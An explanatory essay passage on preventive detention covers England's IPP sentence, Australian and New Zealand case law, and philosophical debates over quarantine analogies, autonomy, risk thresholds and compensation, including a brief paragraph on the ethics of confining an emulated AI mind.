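### England's indefinite sentence

England and Wales made preventive detention part of the prison sentence itself. From April 2005, judges had to impose imprisonment for public protection (IPP) on anyone convicted of one of a long list of violent and sexual offenses who posed a significant risk of serious harm, unless the crime called for a life sentence. If the offender had a previous conviction for a violent or sexual offense, the judge had to assume he was dangerous unless that would be unreasonable.

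The judge set a minimum term, known as the tariff, which was usually half the length of an ordinary sentence for the crime. The tariff was the punishment for the offense, and any detention after it was preventive. Once the tariff expired, the prisoner stayed in prison until the Parole Board was satisfied that the public no longer needed protection from him. He was then released on licence, meaning that officials could recall him to prison for breaking conditions, and he had to wait ten years before he could ask for the licence to end.

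The government had expected the sentence to add about 900 people to the prison population, but courts imposed it more than 8,000 times. Many tariffs were under two years, and some were only a few months. Prisoners usually had to complete courses on issues like anger or sexual offending to persuade the Parole Board that they were safe. Many prisons did not offer these courses, and waiting lists elsewhere were long.

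Three of these prisoners, Brett James, Nicholas Wells and Jeffrey Lee, took their cases to the European Court of Human Rights. Their tariffs were two years, twelve months and nine months respectively, less the time they had spent in jail before sentencing. All three expired before the men could take the courses they needed. Britain's highest court ruled in 2009 that the government had failed in its duty to provide courses but that the men's detention was still lawful.

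The European Court of Human Rights disagreed in *James, Wells and Lee v. United Kingdom* (2012). It reasoned that a state that detains people only because they are dangerous must give them a real opportunity to become less dangerous. The men's detention was therefore arbitrary from the end of their tariffs until the prison service took steps to get them onto rehabilitation courses. They each received a few thousand euros, but the ruling did not entitle them to release, and the sentence itself remained lawful.

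In December 2012, Parliament abolished the IPP sentence, but only for people convicted from then on. More than 6,000 people were in prison under it at the time. The extended sentence, which replaced it for dangerous offenders, requires them to serve a larger share of their term in prison. According to the criminal justice writer Russell Webster, the main difference from the IPP sentence is that the period on licence afterward has a fixed end. Two men who committed the same crime could therefore receive very different sentences if one was convicted just before the change and the other just after.

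The number of IPP prisoners who have never been released fell from 4,614 in June 2015 to 1,969 in June 2020 and 832 at the end of September 2026, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Offender management* (2026). The decline is slowing, probably because the people who remain are the hardest to release. The number fell by 122 in the year to June 2026, and even at that rate the last of them would not leave for about seven years.

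At the end of 2025 there were 1,464 IPP prisoners who had been released and then recalled, compared with 924 who had never been released. Figures from a parliamentary answer republished by Parallel Parliament imply that in about 70 percent of the recall cases the Parole Board completed in 2024–25, the prisoner was not facing a new charge. The board ordered release in 63 percent of those cases because it decided the prisoner could safely live outside. Some of these people may still have become dangerous for a time, since a breach such as going missing can be a warning sign.

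A 2024 law cut the time most people must wait for their licence to end from ten years to three. This reduced the number serving the sentence in the community by about 65 percent, and those whose licences ended could no longer be recalled to prison. The law did much less for people still in prison.

Some people received IPP sentences that the law did not allow. In *Flaw in the IPP system*, the legal journalist Joshua Rozenberg (2026) describes the case of Niki Haycock, who received an IPP sentence in April 2006 for offenses that the law did not then cover. He spent more than 20 years under the sentence, almost all of it in prison and nearly 18 years more than he could have expected under a correct one. The Court of Appeal freed him in August 2026. The Justice Gap's *25 IPPs referred to Court of Appeal this year* reports that 25 IPP cases reached that court in 2026 after a review by the Criminal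 Cases Review Commission, which investigates possible miscarriages of justice.

The House of Commons Justice Committee proposed in 2022 that courts resentence everyone still serving a sentence of imprisonment for public protection (IPP). Conservative and Labour governments refused because resentencing would free people whom the Parole Board still considered dangerous. That risk is real, but the state also accepts it whenever an equally dangerous prisoner finishes an ordinary sentence.

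The government changed its position on August 30, 2026, when Prime Minister Andy Burnham promised legislation to end IPP sentences before the end of the current parliamentary term (The News International, *Andy Burnham vows to end indefinite IPP prison sentences*, 2026). Some IPP prisoners will also be among those freed to ease overcrowding (Shead, *More than 800 prisoners still serving indefinite IPP sentences*, 2026). The Howard League, a penal reform charity, said the announcement should be "the beginning of the end of a terrible injustice" and that ministers now have to prepare people for release after many years in prison (*Howard League responds to Prime Minister’s announcement on sentencing*). On the same day, the government announced that it would keep more serious offenders in prison for longer (Prime Minister's Office, *Prime Minister blocks hundreds more criminals from sentencing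 changes*, 2026).

### Australia allows detention without a diagnosis

Australia has no national bill of rights, so its courts have treated preventive detention mainly as a question about the role of judges. In 1994 New South Wales passed a law to keep one named prisoner, Gregory Kable, locked up after his sentence. Australia's highest court, the High Court, struck it down in 1996. It held that a state may not give its courts a task that undermines their independence, and that this law made judges look like agents of a political decision already made.

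Queensland avoided that mistake in 2003 with a law covering all prisoners serving time for serious sexual offenses. It lets the attorney-general ask a court to detain a prisoner after his sentence if there is an "unacceptable risk" that he will commit another such offense. The law took effect a few weeks before Robert Fardon was due to finish a 14-year sentence for rape and other crimes. He became the first person detained under it and was kept in prison.

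Australia's High Court upheld Queensland's preventive detention law by six votes to one in *Fardon v Attorney-General (Qld)* (2004). The majority noted that judges had discretion to refuse a detention order or choose supervision in the community instead. Judges also had to apply the rules of evidence, give reasons and review the detention regularly. Several justices in the majority described the purpose of the detention as protection, not punishment. Justice Michael Kirby dissented, arguing that keeping a man in the same prison after his sentence punishes him a second time. Queensland's law does not require any mental disorder, whereas the U.S. Supreme Court said in *Foucha* that a state ordinarily may not detain someone for dangerousness without one.

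Fardon then complained to the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors a treaty on civil and political rights that Australia has signed. In 2010 the committee agreed with him, although two members dissented. It held that further imprisonment needs a new conviction, and that Queensland had imposed a new penalty retroactively through a civil procedure without the protections of a criminal trial. It also thought that because predictions of danger rest on opinion rather than fact, Australia should have shown that nothing short of prison would have worked. The committee cannot enforce its views, and Australia rejected them.

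Other Australian governments copied Queensland's law and extended it to other crimes. The national parliament allowed courts to detain people convicted of terrorism for up to three years at a time after their sentences ended. The High Court upheld that law by five votes to two in 2021, in the case of Abdul Benbrika, who had led a terrorist group in Melbourne. The majority compared the detention to confining people for mental illness or infectious disease. The government had not told Benbrika's lawyers about a study it had commissioned that questioned whether the risk tool used in such cases worked any better than chance. In 2023 the official who reviews Australia's terrorism laws recommended abolishing this form of detention.

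In *Garlett v Western Australia* (2022), the High Court upheld a law that also covered robbery, again by five votes to two. Peter Garlett had pretended to have a gun and stolen a necklace and $20. The two dissenting judges thought that robbery covers too many minor crimes to justify detention after a sentence. The majority answered that a judge would still have to find a risk of serious harm in each case. Keeping the scheme narrow therefore depends on judges' decisions rather than on the law's list of crimes.

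Australia's High Court has been stricter when ministers confine people without going to court. In *NZYQ* (2023), it ruled that the government could not keep a foreigner in immigration detention when there was no real prospect of deporting him. It added that a preventive detention law might still apply to him. Within weeks, Parliament passed a law that lets courts issue "community safety" orders to detain or supervise foreigners convicted of serious violent or sexual crimes. In *YBFZ* (2024), the High Court struck down the curfews and electronic tags that the government had imposed on many of the people released after *NZYQ*, because these were punishments that only a court could order.

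### New Zealand calls it a second penalty

New Zealand has an indefinite prison sentence, which it calls preventive detention, and orders that begin after an ordinary sentence ends. A person under an extended supervision order lives in the community under conditions that can include constant monitoring. A public protection order allows the state to hold someone in a secure residence on prison grounds if they pose a very high risk of imminent serious sexual or violent offending.

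The government wanted to keep Mark Chisnall under these laws after his sentence for sexual offenses, and he argued that they punished him twice. New Zealand's Court of Appeal agreed in 2021 that both orders are penalties, even though Parliament had described public protection orders as civil and promised better conditions than in prison. It held that the government had not justified this limit on the right not to be punished twice. In 2024, the Supreme Court also found the laws inconsistent with the country's Bill of Rights. New Zealand courts cannot strike down an act of Parliament, so the orders stay in force unless Parliament changes them. The courts can only declare that an act conflicts with the Bill of Rights, and the government must then respond.

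The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, has proposed replacing the indefinite sentence and both orders with a single statute. Everyone would receive a fixed-length sentence. When it ended, a court could order supervision in the community, supervision in a staffed residence or, as a last resort, secure detention outside prison. The state would have to offer treatment in each case. This is close to the German model, except that a court would usually decide on detention at the end of the sentence instead of at the trial. Deciding later lets the court consider how the person has changed in prison, but he has to serve his whole sentence without knowing whether he will be released.

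### Punishment, treatment and proof

Courts disagree about whether this confinement is punishment partly because the Strasbourg and New Zealand courts examined its effects on the person confined, while Australian judges put more weight on its purpose. In the United States, a challenger needs the "clearest proof" to overcome a legislature's decision to call it civil. In 2008, France's Constitutional Council ruled that French preventive detention was not a penalty, but was so severe and open-ended that the state still could not impose it retroactively. American courts could have protected Hendricks in the same way without calling Kansas's law criminal.

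What the state must provide during detention varies just as much. German law requires individual treatment and may require release if the state fails to provide it. The European Court of Human Rights' ruling on IPP prisoners requires that they have a real chance to make progress, but the usual remedy is money. Australia's High Court has not made treatment a condition of valid detention. The U.S. Supreme Court has said that a state may confine a dangerous person whose condition cannot be treated, and that someone who can be treated may sue for better care.

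European rules on the burden of proof favor the detained person less than those of most American states. German judges gather evidence themselves, so neither side has a formal burden. For the first ten years, they may release a man only if they expect him not to commit serious crimes, and he stays detained if they are unsure. After ten years, they must release him unless they find a danger that he will seriously harm someone. In England, the Parole Board also refuses to release a prisoner serving a sentence of imprisonment for public protection (IPP) if it is in doubt.

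In Queensland the attorney-general must prove the case to "a high degree of probability", but only has to prove that the risk is unacceptable. New South Wales law explicitly allows an unacceptable risk to be below 50 percent. Most American SVP laws require proof beyond a reasonable doubt at the first trial, and in Wisconsin and Minnesota the state also bears the burden of proof at a discharge hearing. But a strict burden of proof helps only people who get a hearing, and Minnesota has fully released very few people.

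## Can it be right to confine someone for a wrong not yet done?

Judges in the United States and Australia have defended preventive detention by comparing it to quarantine. Someone who carries a dangerous infectious disease has usually done nothing wrong, but most people accept that the state may isolate him until he can no longer infect anyone. If the state may confine a blameless person to protect others, then arguably it may also confine a man who is likely to rape or kill.

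### The quarantine argument

The philosopher Ferdinand Schoeman argued in *On Incapacitating the Dangerous* (1979, reprinted in 1981) that a society entitled to quarantine carriers of severe diseases is also entitled, under similar conditions, to isolate people who are dangerous in other ways. Quarantine is not a punishment and ends when the risk ends, and Schoeman thought that the people isolated should receive compensation.

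Derek Pereboom and Gregg Caruso use the comparison for a more radical purpose. They doubt that anyone has the kind of free will needed to deserve punishment, because people's actions result from causes they did not choose, such as genes and upbringing. A state that accepted this view could no longer justify imprisoning a murderer on the grounds that he deserved it. It could still isolate him for others' safety, just as it can isolate a carrier of disease without blaming the carrier. But it could use no more restraint than safety required, and it would have to care for him and try to make his release possible.

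This reasoning also applies to people who have committed no crime. Pereboom and Caruso accept that their view might allow the state to detain someone who has never been violent, if serious violence was very likely and neither monitoring nor drug treatment would prevent it. They don't see this as a strong objection, because they think almost everyone would allow such detention in some circumstances. They may be right about extreme cases, but dropping the requirement of a past crime removes one of the main limits on whom a state can confine.

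In *Is Preventive Detention Morally Worse than Quarantine?*, the philosopher Thomas Douglas (2019) asked whether continuing to detain offenders who have already served all the punishment they deserve is always worse, in at least one respect, than quarantining a carrier of an infectious disease. He rejected six arguments that it is, and offered counterexamples to the first four.

| Reason to think detention is worse | Douglas's counterexample |
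|---|---|
| It prevents less harm | Quarantining someone who merely lives near an outbreak prevents little, while detaining an unreformed terrorist may prevent a great deal |
| Labeling people dangerous can make them more so | Holding uninfected people alongside infected ones can infect them |
| It carries more stigma | HIV carries a heavy stigma too, and often a moral one |
| It falls mainly on disadvantaged people | So can quarantine, since tuberculosis is more common among homeless people, prisoners and immigrants |

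The fifth argument is that preventive detention imposes more hardship on people than they deserve. Quarantine does this too, because most carriers deserve no hardship. A critic could answer that criminal courts have a duty not to impose undeserved hardship and health officials do not. Douglas sees no good reason for the difference. The duty is usually meant to stop the state from harming innocent people or imposing harsh penalties for minor wrongs, and innocent people need that protection from health departments as much as from courts.

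Douglas concludes only that detention is not always worse than quarantine, which a single case is enough to show. He leaves open whether it is typically worse, because that depends on how states use it. The evidence suggests that it is. A laboratory test can often establish that a person is infected, but if the base rate of reoffending is low, most of the people whom a risk instrument flags would not reoffend. Detention can also last much longer. Quarantine usually ends within days or weeks, while most people in Minnesota's program for sex offenders have been there for more than ten years.

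Quarantine is not always acceptable. Cuba forcibly isolated people with HIV from 1986 to 1994. The economics blog Marginal Revolution's *Why aren’t we talking about forcible quarantine more?* (2020) points out that people who oppose that policy do so because they think it was wrong, not because they have studied its effects on public health. One plausible reason for thinking it wrong is that Cuba confined people without first giving them the chance to take precautions, which can usually prevent a person with HIV from infecting others.

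New York gave that chance to Mary Mallon, a cook known as Typhoid Mary, who carried typhoid without being ill. The city isolated her in 1907 and released her in 1910, when she promised to stop cooking for other people. She went back to cooking, more people fell ill, and the city isolated her again from 1915 until she died in 1938. Many people who object to Cuba's quarantine would find Mallon's second quarantine easier to defend, apparently because she had already shown that she would go back to cooking if released.

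### The freedom to choose otherwise

The main reply to the quarantine argument starts from the fact that a person has to decide to commit a robbery, whereas most infections spread whether or not the carrier wants them to. Morse (1999) argues in *Neither Desert nor Disease* that a state can normally confine a dangerous person either by punishing him because he deserves it or by committing him because a disorder has left him unable to act responsibly. Morse thinks the state has no right to confine someone who is dangerous but neither guilty nor disordered.

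More accurate forecasts would not fully answer this objection. Suppose nine out of ten people with a certain profile will commit a serious assault. Each of the nine could still decide not to, and a state that locks them up takes that decision away. Denise Meyerson, a legal scholar whom Douglas quotes, writes that such people are treated as "predictable objects" rather than as individuals who can choose freely.

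Douglas's sixth argument is a version of this objection. He cannot find a rule about respect that would forbid all preventive detention without also forbidding things nobody minds. A barrier down the middle of a highway restrains drivers just as it would cattle. A government that expects rich people to cheat on their taxes may watch them more closely. If the problem is that detention makes no appeal to a person's reason, the state can add therapy that does.

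One obvious response is that a tax audit is a small burden and years in custody are a huge one. Douglas answers that if the disrespect lies in the low opinion behind an action, the size of the burden should not matter. This is one of his weaker answers. An audited taxpayer can still decide whether to pay what he owes, and a driver can still go almost anywhere, but a detained man can decide very little about his life. He may resent the state's low opinion of him less than how much it takes from him because of it.

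The autonomy objection is strongest for people who have ordinary control over their actions. It hardly applies to a man whose psychosis convinces him that his neighbors are about to kill him, since he cannot weigh the reasons against attacking them. That is why many people who reject preventive detention in general accept psychiatric commitment.

Sex offenders committed after serving their sentences are a harder case, because American law treats them as only partly in control of themselves, and Morse's two categories leave little room for people in between. A court could reason that their partial control entitles them to some protection, and so require stronger evidence of danger to confine them than to confine someone in psychosis. But courts still have no reliable way to measure self-control.

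A fully responsible person who intends to kill is the hardest case for the objection. The state can often prosecute him, because threats, conspiracies and attempts are crimes. But sometimes he has done nothing criminal yet, or has finished his sentence and still means to kill. Michael Corrado, a law professor, tried to reconcile two ideas that both seem right: that preventive detention is sometimes the only solution to a grave problem, and that it is never appropriate. An absolute ban would require a state to release a man who was almost certain to commit a massacre. Few people would accept that, so it is more plausible to treat a person's freedom to choose as a very strong reason against detention, but one that an extreme danger could outweigh.

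### Losing protection through past crime

In a 2011 article, Alec Walen accepts this objection but argues that the state may still detain some responsible people. He holds that an autonomous person is normally immune from long-term preventive detention because the state should presume that he will obey the law. A person who commits a serious enough crime can lose that immunity for a time as part of his punishment. The state must still show that detaining him is reasonable and necessary to prevent harm.

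Walen's theory explains why confining Leroy Hendricks, who abused children for decades, seems less troubling than confining a stranger with the same predicted risk. It would also rule out much of what American states do. If losing the immunity is part of the punishment, a criminal court should impose it at sentencing, under a law that existed when the person committed the crime. Kansas did neither when it committed Hendricks. And if the loss is temporary, it cannot justify confinement with no end date. German law comes closer because the trial court orders preventive detention together with the prison term. However, that detention can also last indefinitely.

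Kimberly Ferzan, another law professor, focuses on what a person is doing now. She argues that a state may restrain a "culpable aggressor", someone who is to blame for the threat he poses, but only after proving his culpability beyond a reasonable doubt. This could cover the man who means to kill but has not yet committed a crime, though it would exclude someone whose only connection to a future crime is a high score on an actuarial instrument.

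Paul Robinson, in *Incapacitation of the Dangerous*, objects to states that disguise prevention as punishment. A "three strikes" law may require a life sentence for a third felony, even a fairly minor one. The sentence is far more than the crime deserves, but it makes some sense as a way to confine someone likely to reoffend. Robinson argues that such sentences are unfair to the offender and make the public lose faith in the criminal law, which then becomes less effective at controlling crime. They are also a poor method of prevention, because a judge who sets a sentence today has to guess how dangerous the offender will be in 30 years, and nobody has to check the guess later.

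Robinson would separate punishment from prevention. Criminal courts would give people the punishment they deserve, and a different system would openly detain those who were still dangerous afterward. The state would then have to justify the extra years as prevention, with new evidence. But the benefit depends on sentences becoming shorter. If a legislature keeps its long sentences and adds civil commitment, it is still using criminal punishment to confine people as dangerous.

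In *A Jurisprudence of Dangerousness* (2003), Christopher Slobogin argues that an openly preventive system should require the state to prove a greater risk for longer or more restrictive confinement, and to use the least drastic measure that would work. He would reserve detention outside the criminal process for people whom the threat of punishment does not deter, who may include a man in severe psychosis or a terrorist willing to die.

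This test partly answers the autonomy objection, because the state would first have threatened the person with punishment, which treats him as someone who can respond to reasons. But many people commit crimes despite that threat. If a criminal record were enough to show that someone could not be deterred, the test would cover almost every repeat offender, much as the Supreme Court feared in *Kansas v. Crane*.

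Andrew Ashworth and Lucia Zedner propose stricter limits in *Preventive Justice* (2014). They presume that everyone is harmless, and a person can lose that presumption only by committing a serious violent offense. Even then, the state may detain him only if a court finds that he is still dangerous and that no milder measure would be enough. The state must hold him in conditions that are not punitive, review the case regularly and offer him programs that could reduce his risk. These rules would allow the detention of some people who have finished their sentences, but not of a person who has never been violent, however high his risk score. Ashworth and Zedner therefore accept that a state will sometimes have to leave a dangerous person free, whereas Pereboom and Caruso's theory might allow his detention.

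### Should a pending charge make a difference?

In *Dangerous Defendants* (2018), Sandra Mayson asks whether the state may detain a defendant awaiting trial, who may never have been convicted of anything, at a level of risk that would not justify detaining anyone else. She imagines a state that checks the records of everyone who visits its Department of Motor Vehicles and briefly locks up those with at least a 16 percent chance of arrest in the next six months. Most people would be appalled, but defendants whom one Florida instrument classified as high risk were rearrested at that same six-month rate.

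Mayson concludes that a risk too low to justify jailing the driver is also too low to justify jailing the defendant. She calls this the parity principle. It develops Justice Stevens's point in his *Salerno* dissent that a danger great enough to justify detention would justify it with or without a charge. The principle applies only to detention meant to prevent unrelated crimes, not to holding a defendant who is likely to flee or threaten witnesses.

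A charge may well be evidence that someone is dangerous, but the 16 percent figure already reflects that evidence. Anyone who wants to treat the defendant differently from an equally risky driver needs another reason. Mayson rejects the argument that the defendant is probably guilty and has therefore lost some of his protection. She replies that the state has not yet proved his guilt, and that fewer than 70 percent of felony arrests lead to a conviction. She thinks a state may treat guilt as a reason to take away someone's liberty only after proving it beyond a reasonable doubt. That requirement also limits how far Walen's theory can justify detention before trial.

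Larry Laudan and Ronald Allen argue that a state that releases a dangerous defendant from custody is directly responsible for what he does next. Mayson answers with the example of a nurse quarantined after working with Ebola patients. If she commits a domestic assault a week after her release, nobody blames the officials who released her, because they had no right to keep her. A state is at fault for releasing a defendant only if it had a right to hold him, and the dispute is over whether it had that right.

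The state also saves some money by detaining people it has already arrested. Mayson estimates the saving at no more than about $900 a person, compared with a total cost of about $40,300 for detaining an average felony defendant until the case ends. A saving that small would change the decision in very few cases.

Parity need not reduce detention, since a government could achieve it by jailing the drivers too. Mayson thinks this is unlikely. She would allow detention only for a substantial risk of serious violence within six months, and expects that only people with a record of violence would meet that test. Requiring a charge also limits how many people the state can detain, which is a reason not to detain the drivers. But this limit doesn't justify treating a 16 percent risk as enough to jail a defendant.

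In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) compare confining artificial minds with confining innocent people. They imagine Emma, a computer emulation of a human brain, whose makers keep her in a secure research center and in virtual environments while they test and change her goals. She asks to leave, and they stop her. Bradley and Saad argue that this wrongs her as it would wrong an innocent human prisoner. They also reject self-defense as a justification for deleting Emma's copies, partly because her makers created her knowing that she could be dangerous. Their argument applies only to systems with a non-negligible chance of having moral interests of their own. They do not claim that people are unlikely to find an ethical way to make such systems safe.

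### How much risk is enough?

If some level of danger can justify detention, a court needs to know what that level is. In *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty* (2022), Stevenson and Mayson take *Salerno*'s balance between safety and liberty literally, to mean that detention must prevent more harm than it causes. On their reading, a detained person's suffering must count as much as anyone else's, because the state may not punish people before trial.

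To compare the two harms, they asked people, for example, whether they would rather spend a month in jail or be burgled. Respondents had to imagine both happening to themselves. As Stevenson, Mayson and two colleagues explain in Inquest's *Choosing Freedom*, this stops people from discounting a jailed stranger's suffering. It also avoids putting a price on either harm, which would be misleading because a rich person can offer more than a poor one to avoid the same experience.

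The median respondent thought one day in jail was as bad as a burglary, three days as bad as a robbery, and a month as bad as an aggravated assault. People with personal experience of jail or crime gave similar answers.

These exchange rates can be turned into a minimum probability of harm. Suppose a court is considering whether to jail a man for half a month to stop him from committing an aggravated assault. If a month in jail is as bad as an assault, half a month is half as bad, so the detention does more good than harm only if the chance that he would commit the assault in that time is above 50 percent:

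minimum probability = time in jail ÷ jail time that is as bad as the crime = 0.5 month ÷ 1 month = 50%

To justify detaining someone for a month, the court would have to be certain that he would otherwise commit an aggravated assault. To justify a longer detention, he would have to be likely to commit more than one. The median detention in federal cases now lasts 223 days, so by this measure it would have to prevent more than seven aggravated assaults.

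No current instrument can identify people so dangerous that jailing them would prevent more harm than it causes. In the highest-risk group on one widely used instrument, police rearrested 2.5 percent for a violent offense within a month. In The Appeal's *Virtually No One is Dangerous Enough to Justify Jail*, Mayson and Stevenson calculate that jailing 200 such people for a month would prevent five violent crimes and do 40 times as much harm as it prevents. Some violence never leads to an arrest, but even if police made an arrest for only one violent crime in four, the same 200 detentions would prevent 20 crimes and still do ten times as much harm as they prevented.

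An earlier calculation in money gave a much lower threshold than the survey. Mayson compared the $40,300 cost of detaining an average felony defendant with the cost of an aggravated assault, which researchers have put at $119,812. Dividing the first by the second gives a minimum risk of about 34 percent for the whole period before trial. The detention figure probably undervalues freedom, because it is based on how much defendants were prepared to pay for bail, and a poor defendant who badly wants to go home may still be unable to pay $500.

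The survey's result also depends on who answers and how well they can imagine the two experiences. Bambauer and Roth (2021) used the same method to judge whether prison sentences are out of proportion to crimes. They found that women were more willing than men to suffer a physical attack to avoid prison, while Stevenson and Mayson found no significant difference. The method counts only the direct harm to the victim and the detainee, leaving out the fear that crime causes in a neighborhood and the effect of detention on the detainee's children. The formula also assumes that every month in jail is as bad as the one before, which may not be true.

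For the worst crimes, the same formula can justify detention at a very low risk. If people would rather spend 20 years (240 months) in jail than be murdered, jailing someone for a month would be worthwhile if he had more than a 1-in-240 chance of committing a murder in that time. To prevent one killing, a state could lock up 239 people who would not have killed anyone along with the one who would. Most people who like the formula's results for assault would probably reject this one. To avoid it, the state would need another rule that nobody may be detained below a certain probability, however terrible the crime. The autonomy objection supports such a rule, because someone who will almost certainly not kill has an especially strong claim to be trusted.

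People may also reject the assumption that a detainee's suffering counts as much as a victim's. Stevenson and Mayson admit that it can seem unjust to give an accused man's welfare the same weight as that of someone he has credibly been accused of threatening, and they do not resolve the problem. But to justify jailing the group with a 2.5 percent risk for a month, a court would have to treat a detainee's suffering as one-fortieth as important as a victim's. That is hard to reconcile with the presumption of innocence, or with any view of what a person loses by being accused.

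### What does the state owe the people it confines?

Even if detention is justified overall, it falls on people who have not done the harm the state fears. Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that people who prohibit someone from a risky activity to protect themselves must compensate that person for the disadvantage. He applied this to preventive restraint and concluded that the public has no right to restrain people if it is unwilling to pay them the compensation it owes.

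Mayson reports that Corrado thinks compensation would be "both fair and efficient". It would be fair because a few people lose their liberty to make everyone else safer, which the German Federal Constitutional Court called a "special sacrifice". It would be efficient because a government that had to pay for each detention would have a reason to order fewer of them. The state would have to pay everyone it detained, because it cannot tell which detainees are false positives.

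American courts subtract the time a defendant spent in jail before trial from his sentence if he is convicted. Ferzan, in *The Trouble with Time Served*, calls this perverse because a defendant who is acquitted or whose case is dismissed gets nothing for the same loss of liberty. The credit also lets the state avoid the full cost of detention, since it would otherwise have to pay for both the time in jail and the whole sentence.

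It is less clear what the state owes someone like Hendricks. Douglas notes that past crimes may make a person liable to burdens that an innocent carrier of disease would not have to bear. On Walen's theory, a man who has lost his immunity to preventive detention as part of his punishment may have no claim to be paid for the detention itself. The case for payment is much stronger for people whom no court has convicted. But officials might come to see payment as the price of locking up anyone they chose. Where the state owes payment, it should still have to prove that the person is dangerous.

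If a person does not deserve further hardship, the state owes him not only money but also confinement that is no harsher than safety requires. Germany requires preventive detention to differ clearly from prison for this reason. The philosopher Saul Smilansky objects that a state which followed this principle for all offenders, as Pereboom and Caruso propose, would have to make their confinement very pleasant. He calls the result "funishment" and argues that it would be expensive and would deter nobody. The objection is much weaker when detention follows a prison term, as it did for Hendricks, because the prison term already serves as the deterrent.

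The state should also confine someone only if nothing milder would do. Mayson explains that courts should compare detention with the next best measure, not with doing nothing. Suppose that a man has a 60 percent chance of committing an assault in the next half month, and that an electronic monitor would reduce it to 30 percent. The 60 percent risk is above the threshold in the earlier example, but jailing him instead of monitoring him would remove only the remaining 30 percent, which is below the threshold. So the court should order the monitor. Mayson says researchers know almost nothing about how much such measures reduce serious violence before trial, so judges would be guessing at the risk that remains with a monitor.

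Confinement based on danger is justified only while the danger lasts, so the state should review each case regularly without waiting for a petition. It should also have to prove its case again at each review, because the evidence the first court relied on weakens with time.

Regular hearings do little for someone who cannot affect their outcome. Douglas describes an imaginary offender, Arama, whose short detention is part of a longer program of therapy that appeals to her reason. The officials treat her as someone who can change, so it is hard to say they see her as an animal to be caged. This defense of detention works only if progress in therapy can lead to release, so it fails for a man in a treatment program that nobody completes, or for one whose forecast depends entirely on his age and criminal record. He can do nothing to improve his chances of release except grow older, and he has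 good reason to say that the state is treating him as a predictable object.
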